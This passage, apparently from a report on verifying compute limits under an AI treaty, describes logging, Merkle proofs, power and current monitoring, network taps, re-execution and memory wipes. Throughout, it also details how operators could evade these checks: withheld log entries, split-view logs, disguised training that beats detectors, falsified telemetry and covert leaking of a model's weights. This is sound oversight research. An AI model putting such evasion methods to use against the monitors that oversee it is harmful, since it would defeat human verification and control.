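The verifier's calculation goes wrong at entry 3, where it uses *h*₁ in place of *h*₂, and every later value is wrong too. The check fails when the verifier compares *x*₅ with *h*₅, the value that the chip signed. The chip also signed the number of entries, which is five, and the verifier has only four. The operator can't replace the missing entry with a harmless one, because finding one that produces the same *h*₂ is computationally infeasible. The operator also can't sign *x*₅, because the signing key is inside the chip.

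The order of the entries gives rough dates even if the chip has no clock. Entries 1 and 5 contain the verifier's nonces, so the GPU must have booted into ordinary mode between the two reports. To learn whether it stayed in that mode for ten minutes or a week, the verifier would need each entry to contain a counter reading or a time from a clock that the operator can't change.

### Merkle trees for long logs

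The verifier needs every entry to check a hash chain. That is easy for one GPU, but a cluster of 10,000 GPUs logging one entry each per day would produce 900,000 entries in 90 days. A Merkle tree allows much shorter proofs. Public logs of the certificates that identify websites use such trees, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the following version.

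The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the total. For five entries, that puts the first four on the left:

- *L*_i = H(00 ‖ *e*_i) for each entry
- *N*₁₂ = H(01 ‖ *L*₁ ‖ *L*₂) and *N*₃₄ = H(01 ‖ *L*₃ ‖ *L*₄)
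- *N*₁₄ = H(01 ‖ *N*₁₂ ‖ *N*₃₄)
- root *R*₅ = H(01 ‖ *N*₁₄ ‖ *L*₅)

The prefixes 00 and 01 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a certain entry. Suppose entry 4 records that the GPU loaded the declared model, and the operator wants to prove this without revealing the other entries. The operator supplies *e*₄ along with *L*₃, *N*₁₂ and *L*₅. The verifier calculates *L*₄, *N*₃₄, *N*₁₄ and *R*₅ in turn, and compares the result with the signed root.

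A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with all the entries of a shorter one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the verifier saved the signed root *N*₁₂ on Wednesday, when the log held two entries. The following Monday, the operator sends *N*₃₄ and *L*₅, and the verifier confirms that they combine with *N*₁₂ to give *R*₅. If the operator had removed entry 2, the new tree would begin with *L*₁ and *L*₃, and the proof would fail because no set of hashes could connect that tree to the saved root.

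A consistency proof for a log of 900,000 entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, but it protects only the entries that a saved root already covered. If the operator's computer built the tree and dropped entry 2 before anyone had received a root that included it, all later proofs would still succeed. In a cluster, it would therefore be safer if each GPU kept and signed its own chain and the operator's computer collected the signed values into one tree.

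### Three ways to leave out an entry

These checks establish that nobody has altered the log's contents (integrity). A treaty verifier also needs to know that the log records everything that happened (completeness), because a log passes every integrity check even if the chip never wrote an entry in it.

An entry may be missing because the chip never wrote it. Software that logs workloads from inside a confidential virtual machine doesn't run in ordinary mode, so it can't record what the chip does then. Logging should instead be built into firmware that runs in every mode and records the mode at each boot, before the GPU accepts work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chipmakers sign only firmware that includes the logging, and that chips refuse older versions. An operator might still delay the update until just before an inspection, so Shavit suggested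 requiring chips to attest earlier that they had installed it. None of this helps if the chipmaker colludes with the operator and signs firmware with a hidden way to disable the log.

The operator may also hold back an entry that the chip has written. This would break a hash chain, but some designs produce a separate signed certificate for each job, and deleting one certificate doesn't affect the others. Baker and colleagues propose that the chip keep a count of its certificates in secure storage. If the chip signs a count of 13 and the operator hands over 12, one is missing. The count can include certificates that the chip is still preparing, so an operator gains nothing by stopping a job just before its certificate is finished.

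Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping the certificates in ordinary memory if the chip can prove that it has had uninterrupted power. This would work poorly on NVIDIA's GPUs, because every reset wipes their memory. A CPU that stayed on could hold the certificates instead.

A count doesn't show whether the missing job took an hour or a month, so Baker and colleagues would attach the amount of computation to each certificate, for example in GPU-hours. Suppose all 10,000 GPUs ran nearly continuously for 90 days, or 21.6 million GPU-hours, but the certificates the operator hands over add up to only 14.6 million. The missing 7 million GPU-hours equal 29 days of the whole cluster's work, enough computation to reach the EU threshold. An expiring licence could also enforce delivery of the certificates.

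An operator that gives one verifier every certificate can still show another a different log. Its computer could build two trees from the GPUs' records, each consistent from month to month, and give one to its national regulator and the other to the treaty body. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a log can evade their checks, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Laurie was more optimistic in an earlier draft because people can detect the two versions efficiently, but they have to compare their roots and ask for consistency proofs to do so.

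Publishing every root would let anyone make the comparison. States that preferred not to publish could use witnesses, independent parties that sign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If a verifier accepted only roots signed by four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots could both pass only if at least three witnesses had signed both.

### Snapshots of model weights

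Shavit's 2023 design logs the weights of the model a GPU is training. At random moments, the firmware freezes the GPU, copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage and hashes the copy. A large model is spread over many GPUs, so each copy contains only a fragment of the model. The moments must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could replace the real weights with harmless ones just before each copy is made.

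The hash is the log entry. The GPU can store it in memory that only the firmware can write, which works behind an air gap. Alternatively, it can sign the hash, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

Inspectors later choose GPUs at random, read their hashes and ask the operator for the matching weights. They also look for physical damage, because Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited access to its chips could defeat the electronic protections. Inspectors can learn little from a fragment of weights, so the operator must also supply a transcript of the training run, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The operator and the verifier then check together, without exposing these secrets, whether the run described would have produced those weights.

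Shavit calculates how many GPUs inspectors must examine. If they visit once in a period of *T* days, the number *s* needed to find at least one incriminating snapshot with probability *p* is:

*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − φ(1 − e^(−*fT*)))

Here φ is the share of the operator's GPUs that took part in the forbidden run, and *f* is the average number of snapshots per GPU per day. The term 1 − e^(−*fT*) is the chance that a participating GPU saved at least one snapshot. Shavit uses one snapshot every ten days. At that rate, if 1,000 of the 10,000 GPUs worked on a forbidden model for 30 days, inspectors would have to examine 24 GPUs for a 90% chance of finding it.

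If the rule limits the size of a training run, only snapshots taken after the run has passed the limit are incriminating, because the operator could have stopped after any earlier one. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, although a verifier could compensate by looking for runs half as large.

Shavit estimated that detecting runs of about 10^25 operations worldwide, within 30 days of their end, would take roughly 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors who could each check 1,000 chips a year. A larger stock of chips would need proportionally more inspectors.

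Two problems remained open. Firmware has no information about which part of a GPU's memory holds the weights, because each program arranges memory differently. It also can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Shavit accepted that until someone found a reliable method, some chips would have to be exempt and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

Baker and colleagues describe later work by Choi and colleagues, also from 2023, on ways an operator could fake the transcript, such as joining the records of two different runs. Experiments supported several defenses, including random starting weights and a random order for the training data. But the tests were limited, and an operator can't fix a random order in advance if the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues add that auditors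 would also have to check the code, because the declared program might do no training and instead overwrite the weights with finished ones hidden in the data.

### Certificates for each workload

Baker and colleagues propose certificates that cover whole jobs, including inference. When the operator loads a job onto a cluster, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and where the weights, training data and users' data will be. If the declaration is true, the verifier knows where to find the weights, which answers Shavit's question. Trusted system software on the chips can check the declaration by analyzing the code and data as the job runs, or it can sign a record that the verifier can use to check the declaration later.

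The certificate then ties the code and data to the result. It may also need to identify every chip in the job, because an operator could connect a chip that lacks the logging software to a compliant cluster and pass part of the work through it. Alternatively, the chips could exchange data only with chips that can prove they run the same software.

Certificates would leave fewer jobs unrecorded than random snapshots, but they need much more trusted software. Snapshot firmware only has to copy and hash memory, whereas certificate software has to detect a forbidden model that the operator has disguised as ordinary output, or leave a record good enough for someone else to detect it.

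### Logging every operation

Petrie and Aarne list logging as a possible use of their guarantee processor, a separate chip that would monitor the GPU. It would store hashes of random memory snapshots, as in Shavit's design. It could also log network communication patterns and kernels, the small programs that a GPU executes one after another. Auditors would receive the full snapshots and the code and data that explain how the GPU got from each one to the next.

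This could expose the operator's most valuable secrets, and the audits would take skilled engineers a lot of time. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an airplane's black box. But a secret training run may not cause an incident that prompts anyone to look. They also suggest giving regulators access after a delay, when the secrets are worth less. A 90-day delay would be too long for the EU threshold, since the example cluster could do three times that much computation before anyone read the first entry.

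A language model running on secured hardware at the site could review the logs instead, so that no outside engineer would have to see them. Petrie and Aarne point out that its developers could keep improving the model and rerun it on old logs. An operator that fooled the current model couldn't be sure of fooling a later version, which might deter a state that wants to avoid ever being caught.

A log of every kernel would be large. Petrie and Aarne consider a related design in which the operator declares each operation. They estimate that a GPU might run 10 kernels a second and that describing each one takes 1 kilobyte. At those rates, 100,000 GPUs would produce 1 gigabyte a second. The next table applies their figures, and the other designs' requirements, to 10,000 GPUs over 90 days.

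| What the system logs | Content of an entry | Data over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | Boot number, mode and counter reading (assuming 100 bytes and three boots a day) | 270 megabytes |
| Weight snapshots | 32-byte hash of the copied weights | 2.9 megabytes of hashes, and up to 7.2 petabytes of weights kept by the operator |
| Workload certificates | Evidence of the code, data, model, chips and GPU-hours | Depends on the number of jobs |
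| Every kernel | 1-kilobyte description | 778 terabytes |

The figure for weight snapshots is calculated as if each one copied all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory. Most would be smaller, and the operator could delete them once inspectors had finished checking the period they cover.

The estimate of 10 kernels a second may be too low. One synthetic test in the Blackwell benchmarks submitted about 181 tasks to the GPU per step, so a program that ran 10 such steps a second would submit 1,810. If the log stored only a 32-byte hash for each kernel it had already described, that program would still add 58 kilobytes a second, nearly six times the estimated data rate. Logging modes takes so little storage that space is no reason to leave any out.

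### Keeping the entries secret

Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from their hash, but a verifier could hash every publicly available model and look for matches. A match would reveal which public model a military laboratory was using. An operator can prevent this by hashing the weights together with a secret random number and disclosing the number only during an audit. The hash still commits the operator to the same weights.

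The operator could publish only the root of the tree and use inclusion proofs to disclose single entries. This would also hide how many jobs the operator ran and when. To test a model behind one of the hashes, the two sides could use a small cluster that they both guard, which Baker and colleagues offer as an alternative to a trusted execution environment. The test could return only a pass or a fail, which would reveal almost nothing about the model.

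### Logs that list permitted software

Apple already uses an append-only log to protect an AI service, but the log records software releases rather than the work the servers do. The service, Private Cloud Compute, was introduced in 2024 and handles requests that need larger models than iPhones and other Apple devices can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company logs measurements of all code that runs on the service's servers. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple also promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it so outside researchers could inspect it.

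In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a second append-only record lists all the Google hardware in the fleet. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that the two companies built open-source software for the host, so outsiders can also inspect the layer beneath the virtual machines.

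Neither record tracks how a machine spends its time. Suppose a server answered users' requests on Monday, left the service for a week to train another model, and returned with approved software. The software list would not change, and neither would the hardware list if the server stayed registered. Apple also designed its original servers to keep as little information about their work as possible. They have no general-purpose logging and delete each user's data after responding. A treaty log would instead have to preserve evidence of the work for months.

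Apple's log is effective because a server running unlisted software receives no requests, just as the hospital sends no scans without a correct report. Laurie and colleagues likewise expect browsers to refuse website certificates that aren't in a log. For a treaty log, the penalty for a missing entry would have to come from the treaty or an expiring licence.

A list of permitted software could still solve one of the treaty's problems, which is that the parties holding the firmware-signing keys could secretly sign a version that restores the off option or disables logging. If a GPU installed firmware only with proof that it was in a public log, the other parties would at least learn that the version existed and could demand to inspect it. The GPU would also have to check the witnesses' signatures on the log's root, because otherwise the key holders could create a second log for that one chip.

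## Checking unattested time from outside the chip

A GPU draws current and exchanges data in every mode. A verifier with its own instruments in the building can therefore collect evidence about periods that no attestation report covers, and whoever signs the chip's firmware can't switch those instruments off. The verifier has to install them beforehand, because a meter added later can't show what the H100 did during the week between the two Mondays.

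### Compute accounting

Compute accounting subtracts the declared GPU-hours from the total that the known chips could have delivered. The operator has to explain the remainder, for example as idle time, repairs or restarts. A power meter can test some of these explanations, since an idle GPU draws far less power than a busy one.

The figure for declared jobs is harder to check. Even if the operator can prove how many operations a job needed, the verifier still has to work out how long the GPUs took to do them. That depends on utilization, the share of its peak speed that a GPU reaches on a real job:

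GPU-seconds = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization)

Suppose the operator declares one training job of 2.8×10^25 operations and says it kept all 10,000 GPUs busy for the full 90 days at 36% utilization. If each GPU has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the declared job accounts for all the GPU time. But if the GPUs really reached 40%, the job took only 81 days. The other nine days were enough for 3.1×10^24 undeclared operations, and a verifier who can't tell 36% from 40% won't notice them.

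The smallest hidden job that accounting can reveal is therefore roughly the cluster's capacity multiplied by the relative error in utilization, which is 10% in this example.

| Relative error in utilization | GPU-hours that could be hidden in 90 days | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 216,000 | 3.1×10^23 | 3% |
| 5% | 1.1 million | 1.6×10^24 | 16% |
| 10% | 2.2 million | 3.1×10^24 | 31% |
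| 32% | 6.9 million | 1.0×10^25 | 100% |

The problem grows with the cluster. With 100,000 GPUs, an error of 3.2% would be enough to hide a run that reached the threshold.

### How much computation a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could try to calculate the number of operations from the electricity a cluster consumed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much computation could stay hidden despite such a measurement.

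Hidden work is difficult to detect from energy use because the energy used per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The lowest figure for an 8-bit operation was about 0.51 picojoules. A verifier has to allow for the declared work having used a lot of energy per operation. If it actually used less, the difference could have powered hidden work.

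Kimpson and colleagues call the largest amount of hidden work that the energy total can't exclude β. They express it as a share of what the GPU could have done at full speed in the declared number format. Two limits apply, and the lower one counts:

β = the smaller of [*h*(*r*_high − *r*_low) + *e*] / *r*_hidden and (1 − *h*)γ

*h* is the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work used, and *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy a declared operation can use. *r*_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use, *e* is the uncertainty about the GPU's background power, spread over its full capacity, and γ is how much faster the hidden number format runs than the declared one. The first limit is based on energy and rises with *h*, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it used. The second is based on time and falls with *h*, because a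 busier GPU has less time left for anything else.

The two limits meet when declared work uses 42% of the GPU's capacity, where β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the worst case, an energy total therefore rules out very little. The real figure may be lower, since a single job may not be able to combine all the worst assumptions. In a test, the team ran hidden work worth 41% of a GPU's capacity while keeping the energy total at a level an honest job could have used.

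Additional knowledge lowers β. The next table multiplies the results for one GPU by 10,000 to represent 10,000 A100s, although Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend their bound to a whole data center.

| What the verifier knows | β | Hidden operations in 90 days | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 2.8×10^25 | 281% |
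| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 8.2×10^24 | 82% |
| Also that hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested parts of a language model | 0.071 | 1.7×10^24 | 17% |
| Also that the GPU's background power was that of a GPU in use | 0.059 | 1.4×10^24 | 14% |

Only the first row is close to practical. The second requires the verifier to know the GPU's clock speed, which no deployable method can provide yet. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1 even after re-running. The last two rows assume something about the hidden work that the verifier can't observe. The first two rows may be too pessimistic for frontier models, which developers are unlikely to train from scratch with 8-bit integers. If the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, their values fall to 0.66 and 0.23.

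The team also read the energy figures from the A100's own counter. An outside meter would include cooling and power supply losses, which would add uncertainty.

### Recognizing training by its power pattern

Power readings are more useful for identifying the kind of work than the amount. When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, often about once a second, and the whole building's power use rises and falls in step. In a second paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter on the building's supply could detect this rhythm when the operator had declared only inference.

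On simulated data, one detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of meter readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. If the verifier acted on every five-minute result, a 1% rate would produce about three false alarms a day, so it makes sense to judge a whole day at once.

The detector is less reliable when the operator disguises the training. Of eight disguises, the most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a day the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93 to 267%. If that held at scale, a hidden run that would have taken the example cluster 29 days would take 56 to 106 days.

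All these power traces came from a model of a data center, and traces from real data centers may be noisier. Other machinery or programs whose power draw has a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

A probe on a single GPU's power cable picks up much finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one to an H200's cable and recorded 930 five-second traces while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads, such as scientific computing. A classifier trained on these examples distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

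Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of disguised training. When trained on the other disguises, the classifier caught the hardest one 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98.2% accuracy without a probe. They used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar disguises. The false-positive rate was about 3%, so a single check of 10,000 GPUs doing honest inference would wrongly flag around 300.

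Like the counters on current GPUs, these readings reach the verifier through software that the operator controls and could alter to falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need signatures from a key in the hardware, attestation of the monitoring program, and a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors. The verifier would then have to rely on the chipmaker again, which it can avoid by using a clamp on a cable.

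### Comparing the current with the declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) describes a detector that learns from current the verifier records while the GPU does its declared work, then flags anything different. This suits a regime based on declarations, because the detector needs no examples of training workloads and the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might cheat.

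The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was inference with a small language model, plus idle time. On the test day, 188 episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, interrupted the declared inference. The detector raised an alarm when three of five consecutive readings looked wrong. It caught every episode, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

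One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for a single GPU, but 10,000 GPUs with the same rate would produce about 1,100 an hour. A hidden job large enough to matter would occupy many GPUs at once, so the verifier could concentrate on alarms that many GPUs set off together. The rate is also uncertain for busy GPUs, because the GPU was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour on declared inference. It set off no false alarms during that inference, but the data are still consistent with as many as six an hour.

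The recordings have to be complete and must not include undeclared work. When the study left idle time out of them, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, which a verifier would notice at once. Including some training in the recordings was more dangerous, because the detector could then miss hidden training without raising any extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and later test the detector with work they know to be undeclared. They would also need to record on several days, because one version of the detector, given only a few minutes of inference from one day, flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

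The operator in the study didn't adapt its disguises to the detector, so a determined state might hide its work better. The study also included no declared training, which would make detection harder on many clusters. If an operator has permission to train one model, the verifier can't tell from a power pattern typical of training whether the operator is also training a second. Current sensing therefore works best for time the operator has declared as idle or inference. For declared training, the verifier needs evidence of what the GPUs computed.

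### Network taps

An operator that trains a hidden model will usually want to take it out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from Oxford's AI governance researchers and others, propose a device that records everything entering or leaving a data center. It would work like this:

1. The device sits on every network link to the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header, and evens out the timing, that could otherwise carry hidden messages.
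2. It hashes the contents of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching contents to a secure facility, where computers check whether the declared work would have produced them.

The hashes commit the operator to its traffic as entries in an append-only log do, but here the verifier's device makes them. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator has to keep the keys too. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the optical fiber, so the operator can confirm that the verifier's device sends out only hashes.

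Storage is affordable. An operator with 100,000 GPUs serving a language model at full speed would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. They consider this an upper bound because it assumes that the model sends every token in a separate, uncompressed message.

A tap on the outside links would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, though it wouldn't prevent the work or reveal it directly. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests putting taps around smaller groups of GPUs for closer supervision. For inference, a group could be a few hundred chips. Training jobs exchange far more data between servers, so the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap its much faster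 internal links. Engineers are still working out whether they can tap those links at a reasonable cost.

Nobody has built the complete device yet, but many of its parts are in use elsewhere. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Re-running samples of the work

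The secure facility checks a sample of records by re-execution, running each declared job again and comparing the results. The odds are the same as for random challenges, so 299 samples would probably expose an operator that had falsified 1% of its records. Re-execution also helps with compute accounting, because a verifier that has timed part of a job on the same type of GPU can estimate the job's true utilization much more accurately.

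Skeptics object that exact re-running is expensive. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling together, so two honest runs of the same job can give slightly different answers.

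The verifier could accept small differences in results, but these would leave room for hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, an inference cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The verifier could instead require identical results, but this might force the operator to use slower software that adds numbers in a fixed order.

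Cankaya replies that the operator doesn't have to change how it works if it records what determines the order of additions. The record includes the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among GPUs, and the batch size, which is the number of requests handled together. Only the batch size, a single number, changes during inference. With this record, software can repeat the additions in their original order on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters.

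The demonstration software isn't optimized for speed and would be too slow for re-running everything, but the verifier needs to re-run only a small sample. Re-running 0.1% of the example cluster's work over 90 days would take 21,600 GPU-hours, equivalent to ten GPUs running for the same period. If the emulation needed 100 times as much computation, the same sample would take 1,000 GPUs, and the verifier would want to take fewer samples or write faster software.

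Training is harder to check because thousands of GPUs work on each step together. But ten similar GPUs could redo a one-second step from 10,000 GPUs in about 17 minutes, if they had enough memory and worked as efficiently. The demonstration covered only inference, so it may not carry over to training unchanged.

Cryptographic proofs could one day replace re-running and make the secure facility unnecessary, but they are currently much slower. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had made one correct pass over 2,048 tokens.

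### Memory wipes

In the example of the daily 9:00 reports, the operator saved its training progress before each report and resumed afterward. A memory wipe is meant to destroy this saved progress. The verifier fills all the memory and disks in a group of servers with random data, then asks for randomly chosen parts of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a server that still held a hidden model wouldn't have room for all the data.

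The server also has to answer quickly, because otherwise it could fetch the missing parts from another server. Reading its own memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can measure this difference over a network. Until someone demonstrates it, the verifier would have to disconnect the servers from each other during the wipe.

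Disks account for most of the time a memory wipe takes. *Memory Wipes*, an analysis by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo Design, estimates that a full wipe takes about 24 hours on a GB200, a system that combines Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA CPUs, or 43 minutes without the disks. A weekly wipe would therefore take up 14% of an operator's computing time with the disks included, or 0.4% without them.

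The shorter wipe leaves saved progress on the disks. One answer would be to keep the disks outside the monitored group and put a tap on the link to them. The tap would then record a hash of any model the GPUs loaded after the wipe, and the operator would have to account for it.

### Which methods need the chipmaker

A verifier could use building-level power meters, current probes and network taps without NVIDIA's help, since none of them requires a change to the chip or its firmware. Re-execution doesn't require the chipmaker either, but the operator must keep its records and hand them over. Memory wipes might need the chipmaker's help, because the verifier has to know every place where a system can store data, and the manufacturer's documentation would make those places much easier to identify. Telemetry from the GPU's own sensors depends most on the chipmaker, because only a change to the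 hardware or firmware can make the readings trustworthy.

The power-based limit on hidden computation falls in between. With new firmware, a chip could attest its own clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal instead, but they haven't tested this.

For time the operator declares as idle or inference, current probes are the most advanced option. They have produced results on real hardware, but only from one GPU at a time. For time declared as training, the verifier would need compute accounting supported by re-execution, and taps to confirm that the records match what the cluster sent and received. The verifier could use all of these methods on an H100 in ordinary mode.

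In return, the verifier would have to guard the building, because an operator who could move a probe or add an unmonitored cable would defeat the arrangement. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and of the cables to the verifier's instruments, and random inspections of the equipment. A state might find this harder to accept than new firmware, since it would mean letting a rival's inspectors into its most sensitive data centers.
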